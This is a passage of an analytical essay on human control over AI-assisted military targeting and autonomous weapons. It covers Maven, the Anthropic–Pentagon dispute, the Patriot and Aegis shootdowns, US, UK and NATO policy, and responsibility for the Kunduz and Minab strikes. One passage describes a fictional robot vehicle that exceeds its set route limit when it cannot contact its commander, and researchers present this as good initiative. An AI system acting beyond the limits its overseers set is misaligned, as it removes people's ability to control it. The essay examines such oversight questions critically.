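Many legal and humanitarian experts object to prioritizing speed because faster decisions leave less time for thorough review. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The legal requirement to take feasible precautions supports the experts' objection to a point. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, and a force that has chosen to approve 1,000 targets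 a day has created some of those circumstances itself.

Lawfulness is also only part of the decision. In British targeting, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The article gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is also discussing a ceasefire through a secret channel. He is about to move to an unknown location. More data would not show the decision-maker how to weigh his death against the loss of the talks.

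Software can speed up targeting without reducing the time people spend on the decision. If staff used to need two hours to assemble a target file and now need ten minutes, they could spend another 30 minutes checking it and still finish three times as fast. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a hopeful version of this, in which people leave technical details to the system and spend more of their time on matters such as compliance with humanitarian law.

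Whether that happens depends on what commanders ask for. According to RUSI, one European general spoke of a desire to identify 3,000 targets a day. Checking each one for 30 minutes would take 1,500 hours, or 188 people working eight-hour shifts. If the general measures success by the number of targets and does not provide those people, the time saved will go into finding more targets. RUSI's researchers add that, despite their speed and scale, neither the attacks in Gaza nor those in Iran have so far produced what the researchers would call a strategic victory.

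### A supplier's limits and the state's decision

The company that supplies a model may also claim a say in its use. Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. According to The Cove, an executive order ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and an appeals court in Washington refused the company's request for an emergency stay on 8 April. Lyngaas reported in May that the litigation was continuing.

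The state's claim rests on position, because elected governments and the officers under them, unlike private companies, answer for the use of force. If every supplier could add its own conditions, a commander might discover during an operation that a contract forbade something the law allowed. The supplier's claim rests partly on expertise, because it may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and partly on the freedom of any business to refuse work it considers dangerous or wrong. Its technical knowledge is a good reason for the Pentagon to listen to its warnings about reliability, but does not make it an authority on how much surveillance a democracy should permit. Legislators could settle that question for every supplier at once.

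In practice, neither side can leave quickly. Anthropic was the first company to deploy such a model on the Pentagon's classified systems, and RUSI's commentators say that removing it means separating equipment, people and knowledge, which is much harder than switching off a program. Officers who had learned from months of use when to doubt Claude's answers would have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement, possibly during a war.

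## Letting a weapon system engage within set limits

An officer working through a Maven queue sees each target before approving an attack on it. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). People still exercise judgement, but in advance and about a description, such as any armoured vehicle inside a certain valley before six o'clock.

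### Judgement before activation

Different people make the necessary choices, some of them years before an attack. The table's rows on development, testing and fielding follow the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The other rows describe a typical arrangement, which varies between armed forces.

| Choice | Who makes it | What they need to know |
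|---|---|---|
| Whether to develop the weapon | The under secretaries of defense for policy and for research, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | What it is for, and whether commanders could use it lawfully |
| Whether it works well enough | The service's testers, under the Pentagon's test offices | How it behaves when an enemy tries to fool it |
| Whether to field it | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman | The test results, and whether crews have the training |
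| Which types of target it may attack | Engineers define what the sensors recognise; a senior commander chooses among those types | Which civilian and friendly objects resemble the targets |
| Where and for how long it may attack | A commander with target engagement authority | Who lives there, who may pass through and where friendly units will be |
| Whether to activate it | The commander or operator on the spot | Whether conditions still match those assumptions |
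| Whether to stop it | The operator, if there is a working link and enough time | What the weapon is doing now |

An engineer who knows that the software mistakes one tractor in fifty for an armoured vehicle may not know that the harvest starts on Monday, and the battalion commander who does may never have heard about the error. At Uruzgan, the screeners' knowledge was lost within minutes as it was passed to the commander. Test results for a weapon system have to remain available for years, so the testers need to turn them into a warning that a commander can use, such as an instruction not to activate the weapon near farm machinery.

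Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The officials in the table must also review a weapon again if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially. This partly settles which software updates need a new review, but someone still has to decide which changes are substantial.

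Some weapons that choose their own targets do not need this senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select equipment, not people, as targets. Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode are also exempt. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes weapons that could run autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous because of doctrine. A commander under pressure could change how a unit uses such a weapon much faster than officials could review it.

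The exemption for defensive weapons is understandable, because an incoming missile leaves little time for anyone to approve a shot. But some of the best-documented failures involve such weapons.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks and classifies objects, then recommends an attack or, in automatic mode, launches one unless the crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen.

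On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's electronic check for friendly aircraft received no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed a missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

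A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

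On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar was tracking him. He fired at it and hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was injured. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare them. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

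Patriot batteries also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of their eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 20,000 for each shootdown. Such a rare error would be hard to detect in ordinary testing. If a system makes an error with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p. Testers would therefore need about 60,000 flights without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 20,000. Many of the real flights never went near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher. Even so, testers have to look for likely causes of error as well as count errors, because counting alone would take so many flights. They could, for example, fly a friendly aircraft with its identification equipment switched off towards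 a battery.

In both fatal cases, a crew formally controlled the weapon. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, concluded that the Army had given its crews too little training to supervise such a complex system. The crews practised routine drills more than they practised judging when the software might be wrong, which made automation bias likely.

Scharre contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's combat system for defending ships. The captain and crew of an Aegis ship write "doctrine statements" that set how the system responds to particular kinds of object, and test them before use. They can choose among several modes, from manual to automatic, and can block any launch with a keyed switch. Much of the judgement in an automatic engagement therefore comes from people on the ship who know the settings because they chose them. The captain also has a large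 crew of specialists who train together for months before a deployment.

The contrast between Aegis and Patriot crews has limits, because Scharre watched an Aegis crew in a simulated battle, whereas the Patriot evidence comes from a war. The Patriot batteries also had thousands of friendly aircraft overhead, while a ship at sea mostly defends itself. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, as was the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both aviators ejected and survived. Navy investigators blamed the shootdown partly on too little training with the rest of the carrier group. Aegis crews seem to need the same preparation as Patriot crews, even if Aegis crews get it more often.

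The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically. It recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. The Army improved the software and the batteries' view of the airspace. Hawley, writing in 2017, was less satisfied with the training, because crews take years to become expert and the Army kept moving people to other jobs.

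### What the official formulas require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. When the Pentagon issued the current version in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, who led the revision and later co-authored the automation-bias experiments, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

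Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. NATO's 2021 strategy has six principles for all military uses of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. They closely resemble the Pentagon's five. Governability is the most relevant to a weapon operating within set limits, because it requires people to be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

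Many states that want binding rules, including a group of 42 that made a joint appeal in September 2025, favour "meaningful human control", a term with no agreed definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier reviews to list four common elements: operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions; they have the means and time to intervene; the weapon is predictable and reliable; and a system of accountability covers it from design to retirement.

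The formulas differ most clearly for a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. Suppose a commander sends a small armed drone with no radio link to spend two hours searching an uninhabited valley for missile launchers. US policy could allow this if officials had approved the weapon and it reliably stayed within its limits. British policy could count those limits as human involvement. NATO's principle of governability would be harder to satisfy, unless a built-in shutdown were enough. The drone would not meet Hepworth and colleagues' definition of meaningful human control, because nobody could intervene.

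The dispute is therefore largely about whether people can exercise enough control by setting limits beforehand. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the UN's expert group has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines terms that several governments prefer, so each can accept it without changing its position on that question.

The Patriot cases suggest that the wording of a requirement for human involvement matters less than how well the crew is prepared. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have intervened and had perhaps a minute to do so, but they had little reason to think they should. Requiring crew training and a second source of information would have addressed that problem more directly than choosing between the words "judgement" and "control".

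### The American revision and the UN talks

President Trump signed an order on 5 June 2026 requiring the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan. Public reporting does not establish whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest version known to be in force.

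The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them as needed, which is close to meaningful human control. It also defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so a machine cannot hold a place in it. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". In the same article, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, called the deadline tight.

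Other American guidance points towards more autonomy. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026. The revision describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not necessarily conflict with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

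Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts can build on elements they agreed on before the conference, without settling their legal status.

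Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Seven states, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal treaty negotiations without success. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that several meetings were cancelled that week because of Russian objections about procedure.

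A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, said after the conference that states had missed an opportunity. It wants them to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would be easier to verify than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement, since inspectors could check what a weapon's software treats as a target. Commanders would still face hard decisions about weapons that attack vehicles, because vehicles usually have people in them.

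### Commanding a machine

Hepworth and colleagues argue that militaries should aim for meaningful human command rather than control. Constant supervision depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, and it loses much of the speed that forces want from autonomous systems. They propose treating a machine somewhat like a subordinate under mission command. The commander would set the purpose and limits, and the machine would work out how to carry out the task.

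They assess how far the comparison holds for each principle of mission command in Western doctrine, using conclusions from a 2020 work by a researcher named Bunker.

| Principle | Can a machine meet it? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Testers can measure how well it performs a defined task |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | It can calculate risks and choose a course of action |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Technical understanding may be possible, but researchers do not agree that it extends to ethical matters |
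| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Intent can set bounds on its actions, but a confused battle makes them harder to apply |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Simple tasks translate well; broad missions contain tasks that nobody states |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | In complex surroundings it is more likely to misread the intent and exceed its limits |
| Mutual trust | No | A commander may have confidence in a machine, but it cannot trust her in return |

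Both plain "yes" verdicts seem too generous for a weapon. Software may calculate a one-in-ten chance that an attack will kill a bystander, but a person must already have decided whether that risk is acceptable. Tests also establish the software's competence only for conditions like those tested, whereas a good lieutenant may at least notice when conditions are unfamiliar.

A human subordinate can also abandon a task that events have made pointless. Suppose a commander sends a platoon to destroy guns that threaten a bridge, and the bridge collapses an hour later. The lieutenant can call off the attack because he knows what it was for. An autonomous weapon set to attack guns in the area will keep attacking them unless its designers foresaw this case or someone can reach it to call off the attack.

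Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly hidden one. She instructs it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if it leaves the route and the trip becomes more than 5 per cent longer. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2 or 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to send a request, detects that the message has not gone through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when she learns of it.

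The researchers treat the detour as good mission command, and for an ambulance it probably is. A weapon that did the same would be exceeding its limits because it could not reach the person who set them. Directive 3000.09 instead requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or obtain an operator's input. The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so a force could sensibly have both rules. But engineers who put the vehicle's rescue software on an armed version would have to remove the initiative that made it useful.

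Soldiers may also see human qualities in a machine that lacks them. In another of the chapter's examples, a programming quirk makes a supply vehicle stay close to the platoon sergeant, and the soldiers could come to treat it like a military dog with a favourite handler. This would do no harm unless someone relied on the vehicle's loyalty. An officer should trust a machine only as far as its record in conditions like the present ones supports.

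### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had earlier used the term for a different proposal. She borrows from medicine, where people can write an advance care directive stating which treatments they want if they become unable to decide. Before sending an autonomous system into action, the people responsible for it would write an *advance control directive* setting out what it may do. They would have time to deliberate and consult experts, which a person watching the system in combat might not have.

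Devitt notes that a person cannot follow each member of a large swarm, react as quickly as a system that intercepts missiles, or stay alert for weeks while an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean. Commanders would therefore work with the system in trials and simulations before writing a directive. A simulator could slow a two-second engagement so that they could examine each choice, or compress a month's voyage into an afternoon. The directive would work like a contract, and investigators could later compare it with what the system did.

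One objection to written instructions is that circumstances change after people write them. This problem is familiar in medicine, where Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in 2004 that living wills had largely failed, partly because patients cannot predict what they will want in situations they have never experienced. A doctor can interpret an unclear living will and talk to the family, but a weapon without a communications link has nobody to interpret its instructions. The two cases also differ ethically, because a patient makes choices about her own body, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk without their consent.

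A directive becomes outdated faster in some places than in others. Suppose a commander allows a weapon to attack vehicles in an area because no civilians are driving there, but a civilian vehicle enters at random about once every ten hours. The chance that none has entered after t hours is e^(−t/10), which is about 90 per cent after one hour, 55 per cent after six and 9 per cent after a full day. If the area were four times larger and had four times the traffic, the six-hour figure would fall to 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a commander could make a similar estimate from drone footage and use it to decide when the weapon's permission should expire.

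Devitt presents a method for developing directives but does not set the legal or operational limits that each would need. She leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical requirements. Some behaviour may also emerge that the contract does not explain.

A directive can deal with some uncertainty by specifying what the system should do when it meets something unexpected. Holding fire is a good default for a weapon searching for vehicles, since forces can usually attack a missed truck later. It is riskier for a battery defending a city, because a real missile might get through. In 2003, planners could have given the Patriot batteries different instructions for different threats, with a second check before firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile that gave no identification. They knew that identification equipment sometimes failed, and a short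 delay might have saved the Tornado's crew.

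## Establishing who is responsible after a wrongful strike

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their training and trusted software that other people had written, so the British board of inquiry would have learned very little by asking only who fired. In most wrongful strikes, one person gives the order, others supply the facts, and someone else has decided how they must all work.

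An investigator can ask who held the authority to attack, what each person knew or should have known, who could have stopped the attack, and who set the conditions they worked under. At Uruzgan the ground commander held the authority, but the screeners knew about the children. The drone crew could have passed on the report unchanged, and the command posts could have asked for a delay. Whoever designed the reporting line put two intermediaries between the screeners and the commander.

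Taking the questions in this order gives some protection against hindsight. An investigator who works backwards from the deaths will nearly always find a warning somewhere in the files, and will then be tempted to blame whoever failed to act on it, without checking whether that person saw it.

### Four separate findings

The same strike can lead to four kinds of finding, and one does not settle the others.

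| Finding | Who bears it | What an investigator must usually establish | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation | Compensation, apology, changes in practice |
| Criminal liability | A named person | A prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge | Trial and punishment |
| Discipline | A member of the force | The person neglected a duty or disobeyed an order | Reprimand, retraining or loss of command |
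| Moral blame | Anyone involved | The person could have acted differently and could have foreseen the harm | No formal result |

The conditions for moral blame come from Devitt, who adds that people are not morally responsible for a decision they were coerced into. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a state is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces. A government that violates the laws of war owes full reparation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), and must also investigate its own forces.

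The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 shows how widely the findings can differ. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, believing it was a Yugoslav arms agency. An officer had used an unsuitable method to work out the agency's position from its street address, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show the embassy's current location. Another intelligence officer had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead and killed three people.

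After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million to China for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody faced trial. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought it wrong to hold the aircrew responsible, because others had given them the target, and inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for acting on another agency's mistaken information.

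### Whom the law binds

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its detailed duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The phrase mentions no rank, so it covers both a staff officer who plans a strike without the authority to order it and a sergeant who decides to fire into a house.

Some governments thought this asked too much of junior officers. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it entered a reservation limiting the duties in Article 57's second paragraph to commanders at battalion or group level and above (a group here is an artillery unit of about battalion size). The reservation also said that those commanders would be judged on the information available to them at the time. Switzerland withdrew it in 2005.

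The Swiss concern was reasonable, because units below battalion have no staff to verify a target, but Article 57 already allows for this by requiring only what is feasible. A lieutenant under fire may only be able to ask the soldier beside him what he saw, and the reservation would have removed even that duty. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol acknowledged some basis for the worry but recorded that most delegations wanted one rule that would also cover close combat.

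Junior soldiers remained bound by part of the article despite the reservation. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, reads it as binding everyone involved in an attack throughout. Britain stated on ratification that the duty to call off a mistaken attack applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility of stopping it. An investigator therefore has to establish both, since a screener who knows of the mistake may lack the authority to stop the attack, and a pilot with that authority may not have time to use it.

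Article 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires commanders to prevent breaches by their forces and to ensure that subordinates know their obligations. Under Article 86, a superior shares responsibility for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information that should have led him to expect it, and did not take all feasible measures within his power. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally responsible for crimes he knew or should have known his forces were committing, if he failed to take reasonable measures against them. To convict most civilian superiors, the court must find that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A defence minister may therefore be harder to convict than a general, unless the minister was effectively acting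 as a military commander.

The standard is hard to meet in practice, even against generals. The court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 over crimes by his militia in the Central African Republic. Appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country.

Article 28 also requires a crime by a subordinate. If a general sets such a rushed schedule that ten honest officers each approve an attack on the wrong building, perhaps none of them has committed a crime for which the general could be held responsible as their superior. Investigators would then have to ask whether the general himself planned or decided upon the attacks, or neglected a duty.

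### When reliance is reasonable

The practice of judging a commander from his position at the time goes back at least to 1948, when an American tribunal at Nuremberg considered the case of General Lothar Rendulic. He had devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges thought that he might have been wrong about the military need, but acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had appeared to him. (They convicted him of other crimes.)

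The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test in the case of Stanislav Galić in 2003. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The quoted words prevent a commander from defending himself by saying that he had not read the information available to him.

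Judges and commanders also use the law differently. Nasu (2025) distinguishes applying the law during operations, which depends on training and supervision, from applying it in later judgment. A court can reconstruct facts that the commander lacked when he had to choose.

The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, so an officer who honestly believes that he is attacking soldiers may escape conviction even if a careful officer would have avoided the mistake. German prosecutors closed the case against Colonel Klein because he held such a belief. His superiors could still have considered whether he was careless in forming it, as is usual in a disciplinary case.

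Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the rule of distinction when its commander takes every feasible precaution and still attacks civilians. Some think it does, because it attacked people the law protects. Others think the rule forbids only attacks on people whom the attacker knew, or should have known, to be civilians. On the first view, a blameless officer can commit a violation for which the state owes compensation.

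Commanders have to rely on specialists, and doing so is usually reasonable if the matter falls within the specialist's expertise, the specialist had access to the relevant facts, and the commander knows of no reason to doubt the answer. A weapons specialist's assurance that a bomb will destroy only one building is not evidence of who is inside it. A commander who hears the word "possible" has been warned, even if he does not know how strong the warning is.

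These tests are harder to apply to software. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that a force that uses AI for targeting must also take precautions to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. This is a sensible reading of the duty to verify, but a commander with ninety seconds cannot test a program, so the duty has to fall mostly on the people who field it. They can tell commanders which kinds of target they tested it on and how old its records are, and a commander who ignores that information is no longer relying on the program reasonably.

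The Cove holds that the reasonable-commander test still applies to an officer who neither built nor reviewed the system and cannot fully audit it. An investigator should also ask what the force taught its officers to expect from the system. If instructors told them that a program checked its own data, some of the blame for mistakenly trusting it shifts from the officers to the instructors.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

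In April 2016, US Central Command published a redacted report that allows an outsider to follow the whole sequence of events in the attack on the Doctors Without Borders hospital. American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake Kunduz, and the Afghans wanted an attack on an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. The American ground commander directed an AC-130 gunship to attack it, although he could not see the building and, according to General Campbell, lacked the authority to order the attack.

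The gunship's crew had taken off early for an emergency, without the usual briefing, and nobody had loaded the no-strike list. An electronic fault then stopped the aircraft from exchanging video and messages. The crew moved to a wider orbit after what they took for a missile attack. When they entered the headquarters' coordinates, their sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from it. They searched for a building that matched the Afghans' description and found the hospital.

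When the aircraft returned to a closer orbit, the coordinates pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description. They had been right to doubt the equipment the first time, but by the second time they had already settled on a target, as the crew of the *Vincennes* had done with the airliner.

Several people had a chance to stop the attack, which killed 42. The crew saw no hostile activity at the building. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, which had a no-strike list with the hospital on it, but nobody there noticed the match. The firing began at 2.08 a.m., and about twelve minutes later Doctors Without Borders telephoned an American officer. Nobody at the headquarters realized the mistake until 2.37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

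People higher in the chain of command created the conditions for the strike. Campbell mentioned fatigue and the pace of operations, and somebody had allowed an aircraft to leave without the list that might have prevented the attack.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. One officer was suspended from command and sent home, six people received letters of reprimand, seven received formal counselling and two had to retrain. To its credit, the military penalised people at the headquarters as well as members of the aircrew and the ground force. But the report left out most names, so outsiders could not compare each penalty with what the person had done.

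Nobody faced criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Doctors Without Borders disputed that the military could settle the matter itself and asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body set up under Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the governments involved and did not get it.

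President Obama apologised. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and set aside $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. It described the payments to families as condolences, which avoided admitting a legal duty to compensate them.

### The Minab school, 2026

No comparable report exists for Minab. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still ongoing. Officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November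 midterms*.

A House bill would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon decides when an investigation is complete, so it could delay the report by keeping the investigation open. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review.

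The latest official findings are from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September, but the United States rejects them. The table separates claims supported by several kinds of evidence from those that rest on unnamed officials or remain in dispute.

| Matter | Well supported | Alleged or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Who struck the school | Video, satellite images and reports of a preliminary US finding all point to American missiles | The US has not publicly accepted responsibility |
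| Stale data | Satellite images show that walls had separated the school from the naval base by 2017, and it operated openly | That Central Command built the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, as the New York Times reported |
| Human error | The attackers did not establish that the building was a school, unless they struck it knowing what it was | That rushed planning and the lack of a civilian-harm review contributed, and which individuals were at fault |
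| AI | Central Command used Maven to prepare targets | That staff relied on it too much; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

A recommendation from Maven does not prove that an AI model misidentified the school, since the software may only have passed on the outdated database entry. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir has since added a function that checks the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies. The new function shows that such a check was possible, but it does not establish who should have asked for one before the war.

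No public account names the person who approved the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed Central Command, ordered the investigation, so the general who led the investigation reported to an officer whose own decisions were within its scope. An outside investigator can reduce this conflict of interest but cannot remove it while the commander controls what happens to the report.

Information about the school was available. The building had been part of the base until some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings. At least one American analyst had reportedly noticed the changes by 2019. In *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Stewart and Ali report finding archived copies of the school's website. Anyone who searched for the school would have had a fair chance of finding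 it, so it is hard to argue that verification was not feasible.

It is less clear who could have stopped the strike once it began. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) records that the provincial governor put the strike at 10.45 a.m., an hour into the operation. A munitions specialist told Stewart and Ali that images suggested the strikes were simultaneous or nearly so, but a caption in the Fox News report puts them about 40 minutes apart. If the caption is right, investigators should ask whether anyone looked at the site between strikes.

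Senior leaders created the conditions. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets. Maven had reduced hours of preparation to minutes, and planners had not involved the remaining civilian-harm staff. Review by those staff was routine but not mandatory, so an officer who omitted it broke no rule. The people who made the review easy to omit are more responsible for its omission than that officer.

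The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission believed the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. Relying on outdated records is a different error from relying on a specific report about a commander, and investigators would need to know which error put the school on the target list.

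The mission held that the failure to verify went beyond negligence, because the United States knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's conclusion that the country "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The White House called the UN Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense".

The finding is more persuasive about the state than about any person in it. An analyst may have recorded one piece of information while a commander had another. Together, these can be treated as the United States' knowledge of the risk, although perhaps no single person knew of it. A criminal court could not convict anyone on that basis. It would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person was aware of the risk and went ahead, whereas the mission needed only reasonable grounds.

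Lawyers also disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make an attack a war crime. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that a reckless attack may be criminal, and Human Rights Watch counts recklessness as criminal intent. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the statute.

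American military law offers another way to hold individuals to account. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes a writer named Orenstein, who considers Article 92 of the US military code more realistic than the Rome Statute. Article 92 punishes neglect of duty, so a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. But it works best against a person with a clearly defined duty, such as updating a database entry. Compressing the schedule for an entire campaign may have done more damage without breaching such a clearly defined duty.

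Iran says it is preparing lawsuits in several countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran to pursue legal case over US strike on Minab school*. State immunity will probably block most of them. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had to grant Germany immunity even for crimes its forces committed in the Second World War. The public evidence makes a strong case for American state responsibility, but Iran may have no court in which to bring it.

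### The responsibility gap

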